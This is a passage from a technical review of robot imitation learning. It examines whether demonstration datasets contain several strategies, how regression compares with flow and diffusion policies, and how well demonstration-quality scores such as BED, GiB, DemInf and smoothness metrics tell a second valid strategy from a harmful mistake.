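Chen and colleagues interpret the lower ratios as a sign of more multimodal behavior. But their demonstrations came from trained reinforcement learning agents, not people, and ten clusters are very coarse. The hand's state consists of 68 numbers, so one cluster can contain many situations that need different actions, and a robot that followed a single strategy perfectly could get a low ratio. The ten-demonstration example has two real strategies, but it would get 0.6, twice the hand's ratio, if each distinct heading formed its own cluster.

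The ratio may still indicate how hard it is to tell noise from normal variation. Chen and colleagues' method for repairing noisy demonstrations treats the least outlying half of the data as reliable. It raised success rates by 46 percentage points on lifting, 12 on pushing and 6 on turning the block. These gains rank the tasks in the same order as the ratios do. However, the hand data also had twice as much added noise and far more dimensions.

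### Regression on nearly unimodal data

If most states have one mode, a policy that outputs a single action should do well. Datres and colleagues compared such a regression policy with flow policies and latent-variable policies. Flow policies, like the closely related diffusion policies, turn random noise into an action. Latent-variable policies like ACT receive an extra code that can indicate a strategy.

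Regression was best at pushing two blocks, completing 1.99 of 2 goals on average. The flow policy that generates actions directly completed 0.47 at the end of training and 1.61 at its best. On LIBERO, regression succeeded in 93.6% of attempts, this flow policy in 92.3% and the best latent-variable policy in 97.1%. On Meta-World, regression reached only 57.7%, compared with 73.5% for the best latent-variable policy, although Datres and colleagues call regression competitive. Multimodality probably doesn't explain that gap, because the estimate for Meta-World is close to 1 and the flow policy reached only 34.1%.

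The result was different for tissue grasping, where a surgical robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen on one side or the other of a sensitive area. The 90 demonstrations used each side equally often. The regression policy steered between the two sides and grasped the sensitive area in all 20 trials, while the flow policy succeeded in 19 trials and used both sides equally.

One latent-variable policy had lost a mode during training and always went to the same side, yet it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. Another used both sides almost equally and succeeded in only 13. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, but the first policy's 85% success rate shows that a policy can do this task well with only one strategy, as long as it doesn't average the two.

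Datres and colleagues designed this task to have two modes, so it says little about how often such choices arise in ordinary data.

### The same network with and without noise

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) questioned whether multimodality explains the success of generative policies. They compared regression and flow policies on 28 benchmarks, giving the regression policy zeros in place of noise. Both policies used the same network, whereas earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more modern one.

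With matched networks, flow was more than 5% better on only a few tasks. These tasks, such as Tool Hang and Transport, required precision, and they did not include tasks reputed to allow multiple strategies, such as Push-T. Pan and colleagues then tested in three ways whether multiple modes could explain the remaining advantage.

They first drew many actions from the flow policy in states where several choices seemed likely, including a symmetrical position in Push-T and the start of the Kitchen task. In each state, the actions formed a single cluster. They also replaced the policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should greatly reduce success if the samples belong to different modes. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on Kitchen and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang.

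The third test removed variety from the Tool Hang data by replacing the human demonstrations with new ones, recorded from a flow policy that always gave the same action in the same state. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, so multimodality cannot be the whole explanation. But the gap had been more than twice as large with the original human demonstrations, at 78% to 58%, which suggests that something about human variation does favor flow. It could be hidden modes, pauses or unsteady movement.

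### Where the advantage comes from

Pan and colleagues separated three features of a flow policy: it learns a distribution of actions, it receives random noise during training, and it builds up an action in several steps, each with its own training target. They then built policies with only some of these features.

Adding noise alone gave about the same results as regression, and adding a second step without noise gave worse results. Combining the two, in what is called the minimal iterative policy, nearly matched flow. This policy first predicts an action from the observation, then receives that action, scaled by 0.9, and predicts again. During training, the second step instead receives 90% of the demonstrated action plus 10% random noise, so it learns to correct errors in the first prediction.

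At run time, this policy adds no noise and outputs one action per observation, so it cannot produce two modes in the same state. On the hardest LIBERO suite it succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression with squared error. The fact that a diffusion or flow policy outperforms regression is therefore poor evidence that its training data contain several strategies.

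Another possible explanation is that repeated steps let a policy react more sharply to small changes in the observation. Pan and colleagues proved that, when the distribution of actions in each state has a single well-behaved peak, extra steps can increase this sensitivity by at most a constant factor. In their measurements, the regression policies were more sensitive than the policies that used repeated steps.

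Pan and colleagues' own explanation concerns states slightly off the demonstrated paths. In those states on Tool Hang, the flow and minimal policies chose actions closer to the range that experts used nearby, which Pan and colleagues call manifold adherence. Error on held-out demonstrations did not explain which policies succeeded. They don't know what causes manifold adherence, and its link to success on precise tasks is still a conjecture.

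### How a policy can hide modes in its data

Two of Pan and colleagues' three tests examined the trained policy's behavior, and a policy can fail to reproduce a strategy that its training data contain. Datres and colleagues proved two limits that help explain how this happens.

Latent-variable policies infer a code from the demonstrated action during training, as ACT does with its style variable, but draw the code at random from a distribution when the robot runs. Training therefore includes a penalty, weighted by β, on codes that differ from that distribution. The penalty also tends to reduce the information the code carries about which strategy the demonstrator chose.

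To identify one of K equally common modes without error, the code must contain log K nats of information, which is 0.69 for two modes and 2.77 for sixteen. The policy can avoid the penalty by ignoring the code, but its prediction loss is then C. The best policy's total loss is therefore at most C, so its code contains at most C/β nats. If β is large, this is too little information to tell the modes apart.

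On the task with two routes, this rules out 90% accuracy in recovering the mode when β is above 1.25. In practice, the policy failed at lower values of β. It succeeded 90% of the time at β = 0.1, 17% at 0.31 and never at 0.62. ACT's default β is 10, so Datres and colleagues expect it to learn a single mode. But the threshold depends on the scale of the loss, so values from one task do not apply exactly to another.

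The other limit is smoothness. A flow policy maps each random noise value to an action. If the action changes by at most L times as much as the noise, noise values that lead to modes a distance Δ apart must be at least Δ/L apart. The noise values between them produce actions that belong to neither mode.

Suppose one normally distributed noise value decides the robot's heading in the obstacle example, with an even split between −1 and +1. If the heading changes by 2 for each unit of noise, it goes from −1 to +1 over a noise range one unit wide, and the robot crashes in about 20% of runs. If the heading changes ten times as fast, the robot crashes in about 2% of runs.

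For a policy that gives each of N modes more than a share τ of its samples, Datres and colleagues prove that the share B of samples outside every mode satisfies

L B ≥ (N − 1) (Δ/2) φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With 16 modes, τ = 1% and L/Δ = 2, at least 10% of the samples must miss every mode. Training methods that force a network to be smooth can therefore make it either drop modes or produce more invalid actions.

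These limits don't overturn Pan and colleagues' conclusion, because Datres and colleagues applied an estimator directly to the data and also found few modes. But they make it risky to judge a dataset by one policy's behavior. On Push-T, for example, Pan and colleagues' flow policy went to one side, whereas Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy used both sides about equally often.

### Choices that last only a few steps

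The average number of modes per state can be close to 1 even when demonstrators use different strategies. Suppose both sides of an obstacle are open during 5 steps of a 100-step task, and each route is predictable afterward. The average is then 1.05 modes per state, although every demonstrator had to choose a side.

The block-pushing data seem to be like this. Either block can be pushed first, and even Datres and colleagues' regression policy used the two orders about equally often. Because that policy gives one action per state, the differences between runs must have come from different states, probably the starting positions. Pan and colleagues found the same on Kitchen, where a regression policy completed the tasks in as many different orders as a flow policy did.

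Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, built a policy around the idea that variety matters only at certain moments. A small network outputs a weight w between 0 and 1 for each part of the action. The policy starts from

(1 − w) × recent actions + w × random noise,

and refines the result as a flow policy does. When w is near 0, the recent actions largely determine the next ones. When it is near 1, different noise can lead to different strategies.

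Training sets w by comparing each recorded moment with others that had similar recent actions and measuring how much their next actions differ. It penalizes the policy if the policy's starting points are less spread out than those next actions. In a navigation task with four passages, the method kept more noise at the junction and reduced it along predictable stretches. On four physical tasks, the method improved average success by about 17% over ordinary flow matching and cut the time to compute an action from about 28 to 5 milliseconds.

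The spread does not measure how many strategies the data contain. In the obstacle example, a left-hand heading differs from the other nine by 0.71 on average, but drivers who all followed one strategy sloppily could produce the same number. Jia and colleagues deliberately balanced the strategies in their physical demonstrations, for instance with 100 grasps of a cup by its rim and 100 by its handle. Their results therefore show what a policy can gain when such choices exist, but don't measure how common those choices are.

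Jia and colleagues' ordinary flow policy drifted toward one strategy when it had few demonstrations or was trained too long. They suspect that it overfitted to incidental details such as the robot's exact starting pose or the background. Such overfitting could also explain why Pan and colleagues saw only one cluster of actions in states that seemed to offer a choice.

A consistency score does less harm when the choice between strategies affects only a few steps, but it still does some. In the earlier calculation with k = 5, DemInf scored a right-hand pass 0.54 lower than a left-hand one. If that difference applied to only 5 of 100 steps, the average over the whole demonstration would differ by 0.027. Ordinary differences in skill could easily outweigh that, but between equally skilled demonstrators it could still decide whose demonstrations are filtered out.

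### The horizon changes the count

The number of modes also depends on how far ahead one looks, since routes can separate after the same first movement. For tissue grasping, the estimate rose from 1.47 to 2.27 when the horizon grew from 10 to 30 actions. Part of this rise may occur because the 30-action estimate excludes states with fewer than 30 recorded actions left, which removes the end of each demonstration, where the demonstrator has already chosen a side.

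A longer horizon doesn't always reveal more modes. On Push-T, the estimate fell from 1.068 to 1.005. In their main policy tests, Datres and colleagues used chunks of 10 actions and replanned after two, which gives a regression policy frequent chances to recover from an averaged action. They also trained policies on 30-action chunks and varied how much of each chunk the robot carried out.

| Task and maximum score | Actions before replanning | Regression | Flow |
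|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (1) | 2 | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Push-T (1) | 30 | 0.326 | 0.615 |
| Kitchen (4) | 2 | 3.00 | 2.42 |
| Kitchen (4) | 30 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Pushing two blocks (2) | 2 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| Pushing two blocks (2) | 30 | 1.77 | 1.18 |

On Push-T, regression's performance dropped much more than flow's when the robot carried out the whole action chunk, as one would expect if regression were averaging modes. But Push-T has the lowest estimated number of modes at that horizon, and regression did not fall behind flow on the two tasks with higher estimates. Either the estimator misses a few important states in Push-T, or flow performs better there for another reason.

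### Large real-robot datasets

Datres and colleagues leave open whether large real-robot datasets are as close to unimodal as the simulated ones. Pan and colleagues leave open how much multimodality appears when a policy learns many tasks, and whether their findings hold for large-scale pretraining.

More data could reveal hidden modes. Pan and colleagues attribute the lack of visible modes to sparse coverage, since even a rough grid over d dimensions needs 2^d points. The Kitchen state has 30 dimensions, so a grid would need about a billion points, and the dataset has only 566 demonstrations. Conflicting actions rarely occur at nearly the same state in such data, so a policy can learn to go left from one state and right from another nearby. A larger dataset that repeated the same situations would contain more direct conflicts, but one that added new rooms and objects might not.

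Data from many untrained people probably contain more modes than data from a few operators who follow the same instructions. In Yu and colleagues' study, passers-by used several strategies to serve ice cream toppings, and in Gandhi and colleagues' study, participants tilted a frying pan in different directions. Datres and colleagues did not measure robomimic's Multi-Human data, whose six operators might well have had different habits.

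Language instructions should reduce the number of modes. In one of Jia and colleagues' tasks, the robot could pick up either a carrot or a daikon, but an instruction naming the vegetable would leave only one right choice. LIBERO has such instructions and is the closest of the measured datasets to a large multi-task collection. Its estimate is only 1.01 to 1.03, but the dataset is simulated and has about 42 demonstrations per task, too few to show much disagreement in any one state.

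A team that wants to use a consistency score on its own data can check more directly for hidden choices between strategies by having several operators repeat the task from the same few starting positions.

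## Whether scores can tell a second strategy from a harmful mistake

A dataset must contain both unusual strategies and errors to show whether a score can tell them apart. Most tests of quality scores have only one or the other, but *Good in Bad (GiB)* includes a small experiment with both. In a simulated kitchen, a robot has to lift a pot off the stove and put it on a serving area. The data consist of 20 demonstrations that grasp the pot's left handle, 20 that grasp the right handle and 20 erroneous ones.

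Two methods, DemInf and BED (Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery), identified all 20 erroneous demonstrations. DemInf favors actions that are predictable from the state. BED is an earlier method by the GiB team and forms the first stage of GiB.

### How BED separated two grasps from the errors

BED gives each demonstration i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and learns the weights together with a cloned policy π. It minimizes

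(c/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Σ (π(s) − a)² + h Σᵢ wᵢ ‖G − gᵢ‖ + q Σᵢ wᵢ ‖Z − zᵢ‖ + k (mN − Σᵢ wᵢ)².

The first term measures how badly the policy predicts a demonstration's actions. The second compares the demonstration's final state gᵢ with the weighted average final state G, and the third compares its whole path zᵢ with the weighted average path Z. Both comparisons use a neural network's encodings of the states, not raw positions. The last term keeps the total weight near mN, the number of good demonstrations that the user expects among the N recorded. Without it, setting every weight to 0 would minimize the loss. The constants c, h, q and k set the importance of each term.

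Demonstrations that disagree with the rest add more to the loss, so training lowers their weights. On the ten headings, this would protect a second strategy poorly. With one state and one predicted heading, only the first and last terms matter. If BED had to keep nine of the ten demonstrations, dropping a right-hand pass would leave a total squared error of 6.0, while dropping the careless one would leave 8.0. If it had to keep seven, it would drop all three right-hand passes and keep the careless one.

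The pot task is easier because the two grasps soon put the arm in different states, so the policy can then predict the right action for each. Both grasps also end with the pot in the same place, so the goal term does not favor either. The path term could still be a problem, since the average of a left-handed and a right-handed path resembles neither. But the network seems to have reduced this term by encoding the two paths similarly. In a plot of the encodings, BED grouped both grasps together and put the erroneous demonstrations elsewhere. Other encoding methods put the left grasps, the right grasps and the errors in three separate groups.

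The plot has three separate groups but doesn't show which one contains the errors. Size can't identify it, since each group has 20 members, and the distance between two groups doesn't indicate whether the robot completed the task. BED's grouping is more useful, but it depends on what the valid grasps have in common. If the errors had also ended with the pot on the serving area, for example after a spill, the goal term would have helped less.

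The equal numbers also made the test easier. DemInf compares each state-action pair with its five to seven nearest neighbors, and 20 demonstrations of each grasp could supply enough neighbors. GiB assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, but this assumption doesn't protect a rare strategy. With 37 left grasps, 3 right grasps and 20 errors, good demonstrations would still outnumber bad ones 40 to 20, but the right grasps would be much rarer than the errors. The experiment measured only detection, not how well a policy performed after filtering.

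### Keeping the good parts of a bad demonstration

GiB's second stage splits each demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up an object and placing it in a drawer. For each subtask, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the encoded states from the demonstrations that BED accepted. It then measures how far every demonstration's states lie from the center of this distribution, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the distribution's spread. GiB removes from the training data the subtasks with the largest average distances and keeps the rest, even those from demonstrations that BED rejected.

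A physical robot had to pick up a piece of broccoli, put it in an open drawer and close the drawer. Two researchers recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 that imitated common mistakes. A diffusion policy trained on all 60 demonstrations completed the whole task in 15% of attempts, compared with 40% after filtering with DemInf, 45% with BED and 70% with GiB. Training on only the 40 good demonstrations also gave 15%. This is surprisingly low compared with BED's 45%, so the success rates may reflect more than the removal of mistakes. The differences were smaller in four simulated tasks, where average success was 65% without filtering, 71% with perfect filtering of whole demonstrations and 73% with GiB.

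The second stage uses one Gaussian per subtask, so it also depends on the network encoding both strategies similarly. A Gaussian fitted to the nine good raw headings has a center of −0.33 and a standard deviation of 1. The left-hand passes are then 0.67 from the center, the right-hand passes 1.33, and the careless pass only 0.27.

### Scoring within modes

One way to avoid this problem is to compare each demonstration only with others in the same mode. In the ten-demonstration example, this ranks the careless demonstration last without penalizing the right-hand passes. The careless heading's squared distance from the left-hand mean is 36 times that of any other left-hand heading.

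The factor of 36 comes from the size of the group. When n people give the same heading and one person gives another, the mean lies n times as far from the odd heading as from the others, so the ratio of squared distances is n². This ratio is 36 with six identical headings and 4 with two. With only one other heading it is 1, so both headings get the same score and we can't use it to identify the wrong one. Scoring within modes is therefore least reliable for the rare strategies it is supposed to protect.

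The score is also reliable only if most people in each mode did well. If four of the seven left-hand drivers had scraped past at −0.6 and the other three had steered at −1, the mode's mean would be −0.77, and the careless drivers would be closer to it than the careful ones.

If an algorithm divides the ten headings into three clusters instead of two, the careless heading forms its own cluster and gets a perfect score, which hides the error. Requiring a minimum cluster size would solve this for a single careless driver, but not for a mistake that many drivers make in the same way. It could also exclude a good strategy that only a few drivers use. Finding too few clusters brings back the original problem of measuring everyone against one average.

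### Measuring how much of the disagreement is a choice

Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, compare the variation between modes with the variation within them. For each recorded moment, they find 20 others with similar recent observations and actions, and then look at the next eight actions. They calculate

r = V_between / (V_between + β V_within + δ),

where β sets how much the variation within modes counts and δ is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. The ratio is near 0 if everyone follows one strategy and near 1 if people follow clearly separate ones.

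With β = 1 and a negligible δ, the ratio in the ten-demonstration example is 0.98, which is the share of the variance that comes from the choice of side. A practitioner could take a ratio this high as a warning not to use total variance or distance from the mean as a quality score in that state. But the ratio describes the state, not any one demonstration. It would be the same if the ground on the right were rough, and removing the careless demonstration would only raise it from 0.98 to 1.

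Ma and colleagues use the ratio to control which strategy the robot follows, rather than for filtering. Their flow policy starts from a different region of random noise for each strategy, so a person can choose a strategy by choosing its region. A small network predicts the ratio while the robot works, and the policy moves the regions further apart where the prediction is high. In three simulated tasks, the team trained the policy on 10 demonstrations of one strategy and 90 of another. The robot followed the rare strategy more than 90% of the time when asked to.

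Ten demonstrations can thus be enough to preserve a strategy, partly because the policy uses the other 90 to learn the movements that both strategies share. This kind of control also lets a team train on an unusual strategy before deciding whether it is good, and stop requesting it if it fails. However, someone has to define and label the strategies before training. If that person mistook a common error for a strategy, the robot would learn to make the error on request.

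### Smoothness scores

Another option is to judge each movement by itself, regardless of how many people moved the same way. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) scores demonstrations by smoothness, because research on human movement associates smoothness with skill. Its framework, RINSE, has two scores.

Spectral arc length (SAL) starts with the speed of the robot's hand over time and breaks it down into frequencies fₖ. If Lₖ is the logarithm of the strength at frequency fₖ, the score is

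SAL = −Σₖ √((fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²).

The sum is the length of the curve that plots strength against frequency. Trembling and hesitation add irregular high-frequency content, which makes the curve longer and the score more negative. The other score, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), splits a movement wherever the gripper makes or breaks contact. It fits a simple smooth curve to each part and measures how far the recorded movement is from that curve.

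If two drivers followed mirror-image paths round the obstacle at the same speed, both scores would rate them equally, even if few drivers chose one of the sides. But a driver who scraped past smoothly would get the same SAL score as a careful one. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth trajectory can still be suboptimal, and they assume that someone has already removed failed demonstrations. A good strategy that needs abrupt movements would also score lower, although TED reduces this problem by treating contacts separately.

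The table shows success rates for diffusion policies trained on the smoothest demonstrations and on all of them.

| Task | Demonstrations kept | SAL | TED | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (six operators) | 50 of 300 | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| Tool Hang | 100 of 200 | 71% | 58% | 63% |
| Transport (six pairings) | 50 of 300 | 55% | 46% | 39% |
| Pushing a block (physical) | 100 of 200 | 84% | 88% | 68% |

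Choosing 100 block-pushing demonstrations at random gave 59%, so the ranking itself helped on that task. But the physical tests used only 25 trials per policy, and the robomimic results include no comparison with random selection.

Xu and colleagues made that comparison on Square, using policies that received object positions instead of images. Policies trained on the smoothest half of the demonstrations, as measured by SAL, succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all the data. With a quarter of the data, the success rate was 63.3% for SAL selection and 62.5% for random selection. Neither advantage over random selection was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

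The result of a filtering test can also depend on how the policies are evaluated. Xu and colleagues first found that keeping the shortest three-quarters of the Square demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then changed the number of rollouts, the random seed for evaluation and which saved version of each policy they reported. With the same training seeds, filtering now lowered success from 80.5% to 79.5%. Because they made all three changes together, it isn't clear which mattered.

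### A smoothness score that measures length

A score's name can be misleading about what it measures. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* adds up the power in the hand's position signal over all frequencies and treats a low total as a sign of smooth movement. Xu and colleagues showed that this total does not depend on smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, it equals

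T Σₜ ‖x(t)‖² = T² × (mean squared distance from the origin),

where x(t) is the hand's position at step t and T is the number of steps. Putting the same positions in random order would make the movement extremely jerky without changing the score.

In the robomimic data, the mean squared distance varies little between demonstrations of the same task, so the score mostly reflects T². On Square, ranking by the score correlates with ranking by length at 0.999, and both rankings select the same 150 demonstrations when half are kept. The original paper found that the score selected demonstrations with better skill labels than DemInf did. Length probably explains this, because the Worse operators took longer.

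The score would therefore penalize a second strategy for taking more time, even if it was just as smooth. It could also penalize a strategy for being farther from the origin of the robot's coordinates, though the origin's position has nothing to do with how well anyone moved. If two routes take equally long but one stays 0.6 meters from the origin and the other 0.5 meters, the first gets a total 44% higher.

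### When finding mistakes does not help the policy

Scores are useful in practice only if removing low-scoring demonstrations improves the policy. Bedi tested this by adding known faults to demonstrations from a scripted controller. In the simulation described earlier, where the arm drops the object on the way to the goal in some demonstrations, two scores based on the arm's path detected many of the faults. Scores based only on the actions did badly.

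An isolation forest, which flags demonstrations with unusual action statistics, ranked a sound demonstration above one with a dropped object 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Filtering with it left policy success at about 35%, compared with 36% without filtering. A smoothness score ranked the sound demonstration higher just 24% of the time, because the faulty demonstrations generally looked smoother. Policy success was 27.3% after filtering by smoothness, but with three training runs, the drop from 36% could be due to chance.

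The same isolation forest ranked sound demonstrations above those with milder faults, such as tremor, noisy actions or being cut short, 97% of the time. Filtering with it raised policy success from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% from perfect filtering. Bedi's explanation is that tremor and similar noise largely average out over many demonstrations, whereas opening the gripper at the wrong moment is a consistent mistake that averaging does not remove. Consistent mistakes are also the easiest to confuse with a second strategy, because both involve an action that looks deliberate and that other demonstrators did not take.

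One score in this study rated demonstrations with more varied actions higher, on the assumption that variation showed more exploration. It ranked every sound demonstration below the trembling and noisy ones. In the next study, Bedi reversed the score to favor less varied actions, but it ranked sound demonstrations above faulty ones only 28% of the time. Whether varied actions are a good or bad sign seems to depend on the type of fault.

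### The length of failed demonstrations

The next study used a more realistic simulation in which a robot arm carries a bowl to a plate. Bedi collected 16 successful demonstrations and 64 in which the gripper opened too early. The successful ones ended after about 325 steps, when the bowl reached the plate, while the faulty ones ran to the 500-step limit because the empty arm kept moving.

Several scores separated the two groups perfectly at first, but mostly by measuring this difference in length. Bedi therefore cut every demonstration to its first 324 steps and scored them again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71% for a score based on nearest neighbors, from 98% to 45% for smoothness and from 100% to 44% for the isolation forest. A score could easily pass an ordinary test by measuring length without detecting the mistake itself, and would then rate any slow but valid strategy as faulty.

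After removing the effect of length, Bedi used each score to keep 60 of the 80 demonstrations and trained a policy on them.

| Score used for filtering | Sound ranked above faulty | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Time when the gripper opens | 80% | 13.3% |
| Gripper timing and smoothness combined | 76% | 91.1% |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 71% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the average sound path | 64% | 90.0% |
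| Smoothness | 45% | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 44% | 3.3% |
| Low variation in actions | 28% | 77.8% |

The policy succeeded in 3.3% of attempts without filtering and in 93.3% when trained on only the 16 sound demonstrations. The most accurate score led to the second-worst policy. Across the seven scores in the table, accuracy and policy success were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

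These results are good evidence that detection accuracy alone doesn't predict how useful a filter will be, but weaker evidence about which filter to choose. Since only 16 demonstrations were sound, even a perfect score would have left 44 faulty ones among the 60 (73%). Differences in policy success may therefore depend largely on which faulty demonstrations remained. According to Bedi, the gripper-timing score kept the ones where the gripper opened relatively late. A stricter cut-off might have changed the ranking in the table. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the nearest-neighbor score.

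The nearest-neighbor score, the isolation forest and the comparison with an average path all used sound demonstrations as a reference, which a practitioner might not have. Without that reference, a score that favors the majority would probably have favored the faulty demonstrations, since they made up 80% of the data. With the reference, such a score could reject a good strategy that the reference demonstrations did not include. Neither study contained a second good strategy, so neither could test for this error. Early release also makes the robot fail the task, so a simple check of the outcome would have found every faulty demonstration, but a bad strategy that still completes the task would be harder to find.

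### Why scoring by phase did not help

A mistake such as dropping a bowl occupies only a small part of a demonstration, so scoring each part separately seems sensible. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, tested this on three tasks, again with 16 sound demonstrations and 64 early releases. The method divides each demonstration into approach, descent, lift and transport phases. It tries several scores in each phase, selects the one that leads to the best policy and averages a demonstration's ranks over the four phases.

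| Task | One score for the whole demonstration | Same score in every phase | Best score for each phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 58.0% | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 48.0% | 22.7% |

Choosing a separate score for each phase never gave the best policy. Bedi attributes this to dilution, since the mistake happens only during the lift and the ranks from the other three phases add irrelevant information. Suppose a faulty demonstration ranks at the 10th percentile for the lift and the 70th for each other phase, while a sound one ranks at the 90th for the lift and the 40th for each other phase. Their averages are 55 and 52.5, so the faulty demonstration scores higher.

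The differences between methods are uncertain. On Task 2, the five training runs with a single score succeeded in 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of attempts. Bedi concludes that the best choice of scores does not carry over from one task to another, but the paper lists the same choice for Tasks 1 and 2 in three of the four phases.

Averaging scores over the whole demonstration dilutes the penalty for a brief mistake, but it equally dilutes the unfair penalty on the rarer of two good strategies when they differ for only a few steps. Scoring each part separately makes both penalties larger, so it doesn't help to distinguish a good strategy from a mistake.

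GiB also divides demonstrations into parts, but it removes the subtasks that score worst and keeps the others instead of averaging the scores. A high score for the approach therefore can't offset a low score for the lift. This may be why dividing demonstrations helped in GiB's experiments but not in Bedi's, although the tasks, mistakes and policies also differed.

### Slow demonstrations and mixed demonstrations

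Bedi's studies used artificial faults. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead measured the harm from real differences between people, using the two Better and two Worse operators from robomimic. They trained recurrent policies on sets of up to 100 demonstrations and calculated how many Worse demonstrations would match the success rate from a given number of Better ones.

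On Square, it took 1.55 times as many under robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds. Much of this difference arose because policies trained on Worse demonstrations worked more slowly, as the Worse operators had, and often finished after the limit. The table shows how the ratio changed when Guo and colleagues gave the same policies more time.

| Time limit | Worse demonstrations per Better one, Square | Worse demonstrations per Better one, Can |
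|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

With 100 demonstrations on Square, extending the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds raised success from 35% to 52% for the Worse data, but only from 55% to 57% for the Better data. How much worse the Worse demonstrations appear therefore depends on the time limit. On Can, most of the gap remained under the longer limit, so slowness explains less of it.

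Working slowly can still be a fault. At the 100-second limit, the policies trained on Worse data completed 26% fewer Square tasks per unit of time.

Mixing the groups had a separate cost. If each Worse demonstration were worth 1/1.55 of a Better one, a set with half of each would need

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22

times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. In fact, it needed about 1.37 times as many, or 13% more than predicted. Unlike the gap between the groups, this extra cost barely changed with the time limit. It also remained when training sampled every demonstration equally often, so it was not just due to the Worse demonstrations being longer. On Square with 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed data even led to a lower success rate than the Worse data alone, at 47% compared with 52%.

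This pattern suggests one way to look for a second strategy. If a group's demonstrations contain harmful mistakes, a policy trained on that group alone should do badly. If that policy does well, and performance drops only when the group is mixed with others, the group is more likely to be using a second strategy than making harmful mistakes. In the obstacle example, least-squares policies trained separately on the six left-hand passes and the three right-hand ones would both succeed, while one trained on all nine would crash. The comparison needs a label for each group, such as the operator's name, and enough demonstrations to train on each group separately.

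By this test, the Worse demonstrations on Square look mostly slow and different, while those on Can also look less useful in themselves. But Guo and colleagues note that differences in speed, and not only in strategy, could explain a conflict in a mixture, because two people following the same path at different speeds take different actions in the same state.

Demonstrations from operators with the same skill rating also conflicted. With 40 Square demonstrations, policies trained on one Better operator's demonstrations had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on a mix from both Better operators. That would raise a 30% success rate to 44%. A filter that kept only Better operators would not have removed this conflict.

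Even so, a team that had already recorded the Worse demonstrations would have done better to keep them. On Square, adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped about as much as adding 18 extra Better ones, even under the 25-second limit.
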